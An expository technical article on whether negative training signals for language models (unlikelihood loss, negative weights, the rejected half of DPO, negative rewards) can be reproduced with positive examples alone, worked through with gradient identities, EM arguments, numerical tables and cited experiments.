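# Whether negative examples and unlikelihood terms can be expressed as training data

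## Losses that lower probability, and what it means to replace them with data

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Most of its training is imitation, which adjusts the model to make collected text more probable. In a smaller family of methods, an engineer picks an output the model should not produce (a sentence repeated for the fifth time, a wrong answer to a sum, somebody's home address) and adds a term to the training loss that makes it less probable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this negative learning in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They write that current fine-tuning uses it to remove private or copyrighted text, to train on human preferences, and in reinforcement learning.

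Losses that lower probability are popular, but it is unclear whether anyone needs them. Training on a well-chosen set of examples to imitate might produce the same model. This matters in practice to someone who can supply training examples but cannot change the training code. It also matters in theory, because if it is true, every instruction in training not to do something could be replaced by examples of what to do. Much of the dispute depends on a little arithmetic and on what counts as the same model.

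### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model reads the text so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(a_i) / [exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + … + exp(a_V)]

Here a_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities always sum to one. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit drops to 1 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the second and third tokens both gain probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities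 of all possible responses also sum to one, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others.

A positive example is an input together with an output whose probability training raises. The usual loss for it is cross-entropy, -log p, where p is the model's probability for the output. The loss is zero at p = 1 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01. One step of gradient descent on a single token raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 - p and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Training on positive examples therefore already pushes down the probabilities of all the alternatives at once, and pushes hardest on those the model favours, but it cannot single out one alternative. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which concerns models that translate sentences into a formal language, criticises cross-entropy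 for treating a token that the grammar forbids like any other wrong token.

The KL divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p is the sum of q log(q/p) over all outcomes. It measures how far p is from q and is zero only when the two are equal. Minimising cross-entropy on a dataset is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data's frequencies to the model's probabilities.

### Four ways to push an output down

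A negative example pairs an input with an output that training is meant to make less likely. Let p be the model's current probability of that output.

The unlikelihood loss is -log(1 - p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the unwanted output. It is zero when p is 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The loss was designed to stop models from repeating themselves, and the original experiment is described below.

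A cruder method multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a negative number. With a weight of -1, the loss becomes log p, which keeps falling as p falls. This is also called gradient ascent, since it increases the loss that ordinary training reduces. Wang and colleagues treat it as the standard form of negative learning, but point out that it is unbounded below, a defect that matters a good deal for fixed datasets. The method's simplest use is unlearning, in which a trained model has to forget something. Interest in suppressing particular outputs predates the current models. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) wanted to stop dialogue systems from producing malicious replies and from falling back on the same few stock ones.

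Direct preference optimization, or DPO, came out of a different need. Developers had been collecting human comparisons between pairs of answers, fitting a separate reward model to the comparisons, and then using reinforcement learning to raise the reward while a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning and train on the comparisons directly. Each item of data holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the loss is

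-log σ( β log[p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)] - β log[p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how strongly the reference holds the trained model back. The gradient is easier to read than the loss. A descent step moves the parameters along

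β · s · [ ∇ log p(preferred) - ∇ log p(rejected) ]

with ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The number s lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the model, measured against the reference, ranks the pair the wrong way round, and close to 0 once it ranks the pair firmly the right way. The part with the preferred response is cross-entropy on a positive example, scaled by β · s. The part with the rejected response is a negative weight of the same size. The scaling matters in practice: Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without s.

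The last of the four comes from reinforcement learning, where there may be no correct answer to copy, only a way of scoring attempts. In REINFORCE, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) credits to a 1992 paper by Williams, the model samples a response, a checker returns a reward R, and the update is R · ∇ log p(response). This is cross-entropy on the model's own output when R = 1, and the same loss with a negative weight when R = -1. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, builds the method up from a simpler one of sampling answers, keeping the good ones and giving each a weight of one. REINFORCE replaces that weight with the reward, usually after subtracting a constant called a baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, an answer with reward 0.3 gets a negative weight, so negative updates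 occur even where no reward is below zero.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) study models that learn mathematics from rewards of +1 and -1, and split the training objective by the sign of the reward. They write that the part with correct answers resembles supervised fine-tuning, and the part with wrong answers amounts to minimising the likelihood of those answers.

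All of these terms push against the gradient of p, but they multiply it by different factors. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, put unlikelihood and DPO into one notation, which makes them easy to compare. Unlikelihood multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 - p), a negative weight of -1 multiplies it by 1/p, and the rejected half of DPO multiplies it by β · s/p. For a reward of -1, the factor on a sampled response is also 1/p, but the model samples that response only with probability p, so the average factor is 1.

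For a single token at p = 0.9, unlikelihood lowers the logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.9, and a negative weight lowers it with a gradient of magnitude 0.1. At p = 0.01, the magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.99. Unlikelihood therefore has less effect on an output as it becomes rare, while a bare negative weight has the largest effect on outputs that the model has almost stopped producing. Sampling from the current model also reduces the effect on rare outputs, because they are seldom sampled and so seldom receive a negative reward.

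### The experiment behind unlikelihood training

Language models of 2019 fell into loops when they continued a text by taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). One model, given the start of a passage about a failing aircraft, repeated "we're going to crash" until the space ran out. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attributed much of this problem to the likelihood objective itself. They kept the cross-entropy term for the true next token and added unlikelihood terms for a chosen set of negative tokens.

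Welleck and colleagues chose the negatives in two ways. In the token-level version, every token that has already occurred in the preceding text counts as a negative, except the true next one. This needs only the training corpus. In the sequence-level version, the model reads 50 tokens and greedily writes 100 more, and every token it wrote that belongs to a repeated phrase counts as a negative. They used this version only for a short fine-tuning of 1,500 updates, about half with the new loss and half with the original training loss.

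The model was a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the share of four-word sequences in its continuations that repeat an earlier one, under greedy decoding and under beam search (which tracks several candidate continuations at once). It also shows perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts human text.

| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
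|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Cross-entropy, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Repetition fell nearly to the human rate, while perplexity changed by little more than a point. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the cross-entropy model and the model trained with both kinds of unlikelihood, and preferred the latter in 41 of 50 cases.

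Two of their side experiments bear more directly on whether data could have fixed the repetition. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which had a repetition rate of 50.6%, on the same Wikipedia text with each loss. Cross-entropy lowered the rate only to 46.0%, while sequence-level unlikelihood lowered it to 4.2%. The unlikelihood version was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 18.49 against 15.82. However, this is evidence against only one set of human writing, which nobody had selected to reduce repetition.

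In the other experiment they penalised a random tenth of the tokens in the model's own continuations, whether or not those tokens were repeats. Greedy repetition on the validation set still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with a fall to 13.0% when they penalised only repeats. Some of the benefit apparently did not depend on targeting repeats, perhaps because most of the tokens in a looping continuation belong to the loop, so a random tenth will mostly be repeats anyway.

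These models are small and old, but newer models also repeat themselves, and unlikelihood terms are still used to prevent it. He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and found that some answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, an unlikelihood term applied to the repeated segments cut the share of such answers from 7.55% to 2.92%, while accuracy rose slightly from 22.99% to 23.66%.

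*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Repetition Dropout, a 2023 method that targets repetition in the training data by randomly hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training. The method substantially reduces repetition in the model's output. According to the analysis behind it, changed losses also work by penalizing repetitions in the training data. If that is right, the repetitive output that unlikelihood training became famous for reducing came partly from the corpus. Repetition Dropout changes how the model attends to its training examples but leaves the examples unchanged.

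### What would count as a replacement

For this purpose, a dataset is a collection of counts. Each input-output pair occurs zero or more times, and the training loss is the sum of -log p over all pairs, each multiplied by its count. Rescaling the counts can produce fractional weights but not negative ones. Deleting an example only reduces its count to zero, while a weight of -1 would require a count of -1. The question is therefore whether some other collection of non-negative counts could have the same effect as a negative weight, and "the same effect" can mean at least three things.

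On the strictest reading, replacing a negative loss with data means that the data produces the same gradient as the loss at every step. We can check this with algebra. If it holds, two models with the same starting parameters and the same optimiser stay identical throughout training, so any weaker form of equivalence also holds.

Under a looser definition, data can replace a loss if training on either one has the same optimum, even if the probabilities change differently along the way. This is a natural standard for a loss that has an optimum. It doesn't apply to a bare negative weight, which has no optimum because log p can always go lower.

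Most people ultimately want the same behaviour, meaning that the two models act alike on inputs that neither saw in training. Only experiments can check this, and the other standards are an uncertain guide to it. Models that assign equal probabilities on the training inputs may still differ on other inputs, and Welleck and colleagues warn that two models with equal perplexity can generate text of very different quality. Conversely, two models with somewhat different probabilities might behave alike for every practical purpose.

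Much depends on what the person supplying the data may do, including whether they may redraw the data as the model changes. They might have to finish a fixed file before training starts, or they might be able to draw new samples from the current model at every step. Data from the current model are called on-policy, and data from an earlier version, another model or people are called off-policy. Token-level unlikelihood takes its negatives from a fixed corpus. Sequence-level unlikelihood and REINFORCE use text the model has just generated, although Le Roux and colleagues note that real training runs are rarely strictly on-policy, for instance because the samples come from a parallel process.

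Fresher negatives seem to help somewhat. He and colleagues took their negatives from the model before training. When they took them instead from a model that had already been through the basic training, the share of answers hitting the limit under their full method fell further, from 4.77% to 3.50%. However, a dataset that must be recomputed at every step is arguably a loss function.

The other condition is whether bad outputs are allowed in the data. Training on a bad output without a label makes it more probable, because it is treated as a positive example. Labeled bad outputs might help, but a person who wants a model to forget a home address may not want to keep that address in the training file, even with a label.

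These choices lead to four positions. The first is that positive examples sampled from the model can reproduce the update, because probabilities sum to one and lowering the probability of one output therefore raises that of others. The second is that a fixed set of good examples can bring the model to the same end point, even if it changes differently along the way. The third, contrary to both, is that good examples alone cannot show what is forbidden, since an output may be missing from the data because it is bad or merely because nobody wrote it. The fourth is that data can replace the loss, provided the bad examples are kept and labeled.

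At least one method does not fit neatly into any of these categories. *NFT* (2025) treats the old model as a mixture of a good policy, which gives the right answers, and a bad one, which gives the wrong answers, weighted by how often the old model succeeds. It defines the bad policy as what remains of the old model after subtracting the good policy's share, and trains that remainder on wrong answers by plain maximum likelihood. Raising the probability of a wrong answer under the bad policy lowers it under the good one. The training file contains only ordinary counts, and the subtraction is in the formula that connects the model to its data.

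## The argument that every negative update is an update on other outputs

Lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others. We can use a little calculus to work out exactly which other outputs to train on as positive examples, how often, and with what weight.

### Training on everything cancels out

Fix an input and write p(y) for the probability of output y. If y is a positive example, gradient descent moves the parameters along ∇ log p(y). Take that direction for every possible output, multiply each by the output's probability, and add them up:

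Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of log p(y) is ∇p(y)/p(y), so the factor p(y) cancels. The last holds because the probabilities sum to one for any parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, each sample moves the parameters, but the movements cancel on average.

The identity dates back to at least 2013, when *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* proved it in one line to support a result it credited to Williams's paper on REINFORCE. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply it to language models at two scales, the whole response and the next token after a given prefix. The scale matters a great deal because a vocabulary is small enough to sum over, unlike the set of all responses.

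### One unwanted token

Call the unwanted output k and its probability p_k. Moving k to the other side of the identity gives

p_k ∇ log p_k = - Σ p_j ∇ log p_j, summed over every j except k.

A descent step on the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p_k), moves the parameters along ∇ log(1 - p_k). Differentiating and then substituting the line above gives

∇ log(1 - p_k) = - [p_k / (1 - p_k)] ∇ log p_k = Σ [p_j / (1 - p_k)] ∇ log p_j

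again over every j except k. The fractions p_j / (1 - p_k) are the model's own probabilities with k struck out and the rest scaled up until they sum to one. Call this distribution q. The right-hand side is then the average update on a positive example drawn from q. To imitate the unlikelihood loss, draw one output from the model, excluding k, and train on it by ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of one. The expected update is the same.

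A negative weight of -1 moves the parameters along -∇ log p_k. Dividing the rearranged identity by p_k gives

-∇ log p_k = [(1 - p_k) / p_k] Σ q_j ∇ log p_j

so the draw is the same but its weight is now (1 - p_k) / p_k.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and B is the unwanted one. The negative-weight loss uses a weight of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The last two columns show which way one descent step moves each logit.

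| Token | Probability p | Target q | Unlikelihood | Negative weight of -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.714 | +0.214 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | -0.300 | -0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.214 | +0.064 | +0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.071 | +0.021 | +0.05 |

The unlikelihood column is q minus p, which is also the cross-entropy step toward the target q. Multiplying it by 2.33 gives the last column.

A single draw gives different numbers. If A is drawn, the logits change by +0.5, -0.3, -0.15 and -0.05. If D is drawn, which happens one time in fourteen, they change by -0.5, -0.3, -0.15 and +0.95. B's logit falls by 0.3 either way, so the noise is only in how the other logits change.

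A program can avoid the noise by using q itself as the target instead of a single correct token. The two updates are then equal at every step, which meets the strictest standard of replacement. With sampled tokens, they are equal only on average. This is a weaker equivalence because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so two series of updates with the same average but different amounts of noise can change a model in different ways.

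The noise becomes very large when a negative weight falls on a rare token. If p_k is 0.001, the weight on the draw is 999. For another token that holds about half of the remaining probability, the negative weight should raise the logit by about 0.5, but one weighted draw moves it up or down by about 500. Reducing the error to a tenth of the intended step would require averaging about a hundred million draws. In practice, then, target probabilities can replace a bare negative weight on a rare token exactly, but sampled text can hardly replace it at all.

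### What happens when the model is nearly certain

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same logit gradients in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, where they use unlikelihood to suppress wrong solutions. They point out that the gradient on every other token's logit contains the factor p_k / (1 - p_k), which is 99 when p_k is 0.99, and conclude that the gradient explodes. They therefore recommend a very small coefficient on the unlikelihood term, such as 0.0001. Tuan and Wang also describe the unlikelihood update as exploding.

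The factor is right, but it multiplies probabilities that add up to only 0.01. The pushes on all the other tokens therefore total 0.99, and this total can never exceed one. The equivalence implies a bound because an average of cross-entropy updates cannot be larger than the largest of them. The loss grows without limit as p_k approaches one, but its gradient at the logits doesn't.

The instability may have a different cause. If the model is 99% sure of a comma, then q is the distribution over the tokens that share the remaining 1%, and unlikelihood trains on q at full weight. A wrong solution contains many commas. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, worry about these confident and trivial tokens. They too describe exploding gradients, although they also write that the gradient approaches a maximum. As a remedy, they pass the unlikelihood loss through the logistic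 function, which turns it into 1/(2 - p_k).

The same substitution works for this penalty and for any other loss f(p_k) that rises with p_k. The update equals the update from training on a draw from q with weight f'(p_k) · (1 - p_k), where f' is the derivative of f. In the table, p stands for p_k.

| Loss on the unwanted token | Weight on the draw | p = 0.001 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
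| Unlikelihood, -log(1 - p) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative weight, log p | (1 - p)/p | 999 | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| The probability itself, p | 1 - p | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Bounded penalty, 1/(2 - p) | (1 - p)/(2 - p)² | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood is the only loss in the table that keeps its full weight on a token the model is almost certain of. Zhu and colleagues use the probability itself as the loss on wrong answers, so the update is small when the model is confident in a token. They consider this an advantage because it leaves grammar and other basic knowledge alone.

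### Unlikelihood as the likelihood of "not k"

The quantity 1 - p_k is the probability that the model produces any output other than k. Suppose somebody draws one output from the model and reports only that it was not k. The log-likelihood of this report is log(1 - p_k), and the unlikelihood loss is the negative of that number. Unlikelihood training is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood applied to an observation that rules out k but doesn't identify which output was drawn.

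Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard statistical method for incomplete observations that alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current model to fill in the missing information, by computing the probability of each complete outcome given the observation. If the observation is "not k", the probability of any other outcome j is p_j / (1 - p_k), which is q. The M-step trains the model on the completed data as if it had been observed. Drawing a replacement from q is therefore a sampled E-step, and training on the replacement is a small part of an M-step.

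EM also tells us what happens if nobody redraws. Compute q once, keep it fixed, and let p' stand for the model's probabilities after some training toward it. Because the logarithm is concave,

log(1 - p'_k) ≥ log(1 - p_k) + Σ q_j log(p'_j / p_j)

with the sum over every j except k. The sum is the improvement in cross-entropy against the fixed target. So as long as the model fits the old q better than it did at the start, k has become less likely, and by at least a guaranteed amount. If the model is free to assign any probabilities at all, a complete M-step ends at p' = q, where k has probability zero.

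A weight of -1 can't be read as an observation in this way. Its loss is log p_k, which could be minus the log-likelihood of an observation only if that observation had probability 1/p_k, which is more than one. No single honest report is as strong as a negative weight on a rare output, so the positive example that is drawn needs a large weight to make up the difference, 999 when p_k is 0.001.

### From one token to a rejected response

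The obvious version of the recipe fails for a typical rejected response in a preference dataset, because such responses are usually hundreds of tokens long. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ as a whole. If k is the whole response, the recipe is to draw another response from the model with this one excluded. The model would practically never have drawn the excluded response anyway, so the replacement is effectively a plain sample from the model, and the updates from training on plain samples cancel out on average.

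The equations still hold but are of no use. Under the unlikelihood loss, the expected update is about twenty orders of magnitude smaller than the noise. With a negative weight of -1, the single draw gets a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁹. Computing the average exactly requires summing over every possible response, which Han and Hu note is intractable, whereas the corresponding sum over next tokens has only one term per vocabulary token.

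The recipe does work token by token. Since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a negative weight on the response is a negative weight on each token in its place, and the derivation applies at each place separately. For every position in the rejected response:

1. Keep the prompt and the rejected text up to that position as context.
2. Remove the token that came next.
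3. Draw a different token from the model's distribution at that point.
4. Train on that token alone, leaving the context out of the loss.

In the example, this produces 200 positive one-token examples. For a negative weight of -1, each has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and together they replace one example with a weight of 2 × 10¹⁹. For the rejected half of DPO, the weights are also multiplied by β · s, which is the same at every position.

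If the training data must contain complete answers, one can let the model continue after the replacement token and train on the continuation too. The continuation is a plain sample from the model, so on average it contributes nothing to the update, though it does add noise.

The construction reproduces the original loss exactly for a negative weight, but for unlikelihood it implies more than the original observation. Rejecting a response means only that at least one token should differ, while unlikelihood at every prefix treats each token as wrong given the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the rejected response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". After "The capital of Australia is", the replacement might well be "Canberra". But after "The capital of", the construction trains the model on some token other than "Australia", although "Australia" was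 correct. Welleck and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by penalising only the tokens that belonged to a repeated phrase, whereas Mu and colleagues apply the loss to every token of a wrong solution.

Wrong solutions to mathematics problems contain many tokens that are not themselves mistakes. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) scores each token of an incorrect response by how far penalising it would reduce the likelihood of the correct responses. Many of the highest-scoring tokens belong to correct steps, and in one example they include "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

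Pei and colleagues try to identify the tokens at fault automatically. Their model writes an instruction that would make it reason badly about the problem, for instance by acting as a careless reasoner. They then compare the probability of each token in the model's own answer with and without the instruction, and penalise only the tokens that the instruction makes more likely. In terms of data, this selects the prefixes at which to substitute a token. Accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These gains come from the whole method, which also includes the bounded penalty and a term that keeps the model near its starting point, so they are only indirect evidence that selecting tokens this way helps.

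The construction also leaves the rejected text in the data, because all of it except the final token appears somewhere as context. This is a problem if the text is something like a home address. The construction works only if the training system leaves the context out of the loss. Otherwise the rejected text becomes a positive example.

### Rewards of +1 and -1

Reinforcement learning seems to offer the easiest way to replace negative examples with positive ones. The expected REINFORCE update is the average of R · ∇ log p(y) over the model's own samples. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the average of ∇ log p(y), which is zero. Rewards of +1 for right answers and -1 for wrong ones therefore give the same expected update as rewards of 2 and 0. With rewards of 2 and 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, and each right answer is a positive example with a weight of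 2. This is the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning (sample, discard the wrong answers, train on the rest), provided that the samples come from the current model at every step and every right answer in the batch has the same weight.

One can also shift the rewards down, to 0 and -2, and train only on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues separate the loss for right answers, which is minus the probability of answering correctly, from the loss for wrong answers, which is the probability of answering incorrectly. These losses differ by exactly one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients are equal.

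In their experiments, the two kinds of training produced quite different models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a first-attempt accuracy of 74.1% on the MATH test set when trained on right answers alone, and 75.7% when trained on wrong answers alone. The gap was wider when the models had 256 attempts at each problem. The model trained on right answers solved 91.2% of the problems at least once, and the model trained on wrong answers solved 96.9%.

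This does not refute the identity, because the training departed from its conditions. The loss that Zhu and colleagues give for a single response divides by the response's length, but the plain average of ∇ log p(y) is zero only when every response has equal weight. With the division, a constant added to every reward becomes a small bonus for short answers. They also split each batch of samples into smaller batches, so some updates used samples from a slightly older model. Each batch was also finite, so the average over its samples need not be exactly zero. The comparison does not separate the effects of these departures, but it shows that equal expected gradients are a poor guarantee of equal behaviour.

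Suppose a model solves a problem one time in a hundred and samples eight answers. The probability that all eight are wrong is 0.92. In that case, rewards of 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones produce no update, while rewards of +1 and -1 produce eight negative updates. By the identity, the average negative update on a wrong answer equals the average positive update on a right answer multiplied by the odds of being right, here about 0.01. Eight wrong answers together therefore contribute, on average, about a twelfth as much as one right answer. If the model cannot produce a right answer, their average contribution is zero, since each one only pushes the model toward its other mistakes.

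*ABC* (2026) completely solves a small case with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a single adjustable logit. Let p be the probability of the right answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update from one sample has a variance of p(1-p)³. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline changes the variance to p(1-p)(1-2p)², which is larger when p is above two thirds.

In the same model, +1 and -1 give the same average update as 2 and 0, which is 2p(1-p), but the variances are p(1-p)(1-2p)² and 4p(1-p)³ respectively. At p = 0.1 these are 0.058 and 0.292, so discarding the wrong answers gives the updates about five times the variance. At p = 0.9 they are 0.058 and 0.004, because most of the noise then comes from the wrong answers. The two variances are equal at p = 0.75. Discarding negatives therefore adds the most variance when the model is usually wrong.

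Many current methods subtract the average reward of the group of answers sampled for the same prompt. After that subtraction, rewards of +1 and -1 give the same update as 2 and 0 in every batch, not only on average. Wrong answers get negative weights under either scheme when the group also contains right ones. If all the answers are wrong, every weight is zero even with the negative reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. Pei and colleagues mention this weakness as a motive for their own method. All of this assumes samples from the current model. Han and Hu show that a constant shift does alter the update once a system uses older samples and clips the correction for their age.

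### The draws go stale, and they are no better than the model

The recipe matches a negative loss exactly only if it takes new draws as the model changes. In the four-token example, one unlikelihood step, with a step size of one applied directly to the logits, changes the probabilities to 0.588, 0.211, 0.152 and 0.049. A's share of the next draw rises from 0.714 to 0.746, while the shares of C and D fall. This happens because a negative update raises the logit of the most likely alternative most, which *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves and which is known as the squeezing effect. A file of draws made at the start would keep the original proportions. Training on it would still suppress B, by the EM inequality, but would divide the probability B loses somewhat differently among the other tokens. For a negative weight of -1, the weights in the file would also become outdated, because the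 weight on the draw should rise from 2.33 to 3.74 as B falls from 0.3 to 0.211.

Only the replacement tokens have to be sampled from the current model. The identity holds after any prefix, so the rejected text used as context can come from an old model or a person.

Another limit is that the draws come from the model's other outputs, in proportion to their probability under the model, so they can also be wrong. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and A to D are the answers 398, 418, 428 and 408, then rejecting 418 means training on 398 in 71% of draws and on 408, the correct answer, in 7%. The negative loss has exactly the same effect, though it is harder to see there, so the replacement does not introduce this problem.

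Whether the other outputs are good depends on the model. The maths models that Zhu and colleagues trained evidently had good alternatives. Training on wrong answers alone raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7%, which they interpret as refining the model's existing knowledge. Mu and colleagues likewise expect suppressed probability to go to "potentially correct" alternatives, but their results give this less support. They compared training on 50,000 correct solutions with training on the same solutions plus an unlikelihood term on 50,000 confident wrong ones. Before any reinforcement learning, the added term lowered average first-attempt accuracy from 26.2% to 25.6% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% on a 7-billion-parameter one. This is a weak test, because they kept the coefficient on the wrong solutions very small and wanted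 more varied answers as well as more accurate ones.

To train on 408 more often than the model would output it, someone has to know that 408 is right, and knowing that 418 is wrong isn't enough to establish that.

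## The argument that a fixed set of good examples can reach the same end point

A fixed set of examples cannot match a negative loss step by step, but it may still lead to the same final model. For some losses, we can write that final model down.

### One context and one unwanted token

Take a single context and suppose that the training data continue it with token j in a share d_j of cases. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the model copies those shares, so that p_j = d_j. Now add an unlikelihood term of strength a on one token, k. The loss becomes

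-Σ d_j log p_j - a log(1 - p_k)

The new term depends only on p_k, so at the minimum the other tokens keep the proportions they have in the data. The part of the loss that depends on p_k is

-d_k log p_k - (1 - d_k + a) log(1 - p_k)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

p_k = d_k / (1 + a)

Every other token j ends with probability d_j multiplied by (1 - p_k) / (1 - d_k). If d_k is 0.3 and a is 1, the probability of k ends at 0.15 and the other probabilities rise by a factor of 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21.

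Plain cross-entropy has the same minimum on a larger dataset, made of the N original examples plus a · N more drawn from the same data with k left out. The token k still occurs N · d_k times, but out of N(1 + a) examples, so its share is d_k / (1 + a). The table shows the calculation for 100 original examples and a = 1, with B as the unwanted token.

| Token | Original examples | Added examples | Total | Final share |
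|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 71.4 | 121.4 | 0.607 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.150 |
| C | 15 | 21.4 | 36.4 | 0.182 |
| D | 5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 0.061 |

Deleting examples also works. Keeping about 12 of the 30 Bs and adding nothing gives B the same share of 0.15. As a grows, the optimum for B approaches zero, and the matching dataset contains no Bs.

The two losses have the same minimum but are different functions. The loss on the added examples equals the unlikelihood term plus a second term, which measures how far the model's proportions among A, C and D are from those in the data. This second term is smallest at the minimum of the unlikelihood loss, so adding it changes the path training takes but not the end point.

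However, the formula is not useful for understanding the best-known application of the loss, the token-level version by Welleck and colleagues, which never penalises the true next token. A long context usually occurs only once in a corpus, so the penalised tokens have a data share of zero there, and 0 / (1 + a) is zero for any a. A model that could fit every context separately would give those tokens no probability with or without the unlikelihood term. The term did make a difference in their experiments, presumably because real models cannot fit every context separately.

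### When contexts share parameters

A neural network computes its probabilities for all contexts from the same parameters, so examples added for one context also change its probabilities in other contexts. As an extreme case of this problem, suppose the model cannot tell two contexts apart and must give both the same probabilities. Each context has 100 examples, 30 of which continue with k. The other 70 continue with A in the first context and with C in the second. We want to penalise k in the first context only, with strength 1.

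| Training | k | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on k in the first context | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 added draws from the first context's data without k | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 100 added draws from the final unlikelihood model without k | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The unlikelihood term lowers the probability of k and lets the data, which contain A and C equally often, determine how the remaining probability is divided. The dataset also lowers k by the right amount, but its draws from the first context's data are all A, so they shift the shared probabilities toward A.

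Using draws from the final model fixes this in general. The identity in the previous section shows that an unlikelihood update equals the average update on draws from the current model with k excluded. At the end of unlikelihood training, the total gradient is zero. If we freeze the draws from the model at that point, the gradient on the enlarged dataset is also zero there. The EM inequality gives a stronger result. The loss on the frozen draws is always at least the unlikelihood loss plus a constant, with equality at the final model. So if that model is the best possible under the unlikelihood loss, it is also the best possible for the dataset.

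But sampling the examples requires a model already trained with the unlikelihood loss, so the file doesn't remove the need for that loss. The file is a way to copy the model, perhaps into another network or for somebody who cannot change the training code. Gradient descent on the file might also reach a different end point, since a large network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero.

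### Rewards with a KL penalty

The situation is better for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because here we can describe the final model before training. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give its optimum, which they take from earlier work:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective can be rewritten in terms of p* as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the trained model to p*, so it is highest when the trained model equals p*.

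A sample from p* is an ordinary positive example, and cross-entropy on enough such samples also has p* as its optimum. Drawing them requires only the reference model and the reward. One can sample responses from the reference model and keep each with probability exp((r - r_max)/β), where r is its reward and r_max is the highest possible reward, until there are enough. The samples can stay fixed as the trained model changes.

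Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. Of 1,000 sampled answers, the procedure keeps all 200 right ones and about 13.5% of the 800 wrong ones, or 108. A model trained on this file ends up right 65% of the time, the same rate that reinforcement learning would produce. So the dataset that reproduces a penalty on wrong answers still includes wrong answers, unlabelled, as examples to imitate, but fewer than the reference model would write. At β = 0.1, the procedure keeps only one wrong answer in about 22,000 and is practically rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

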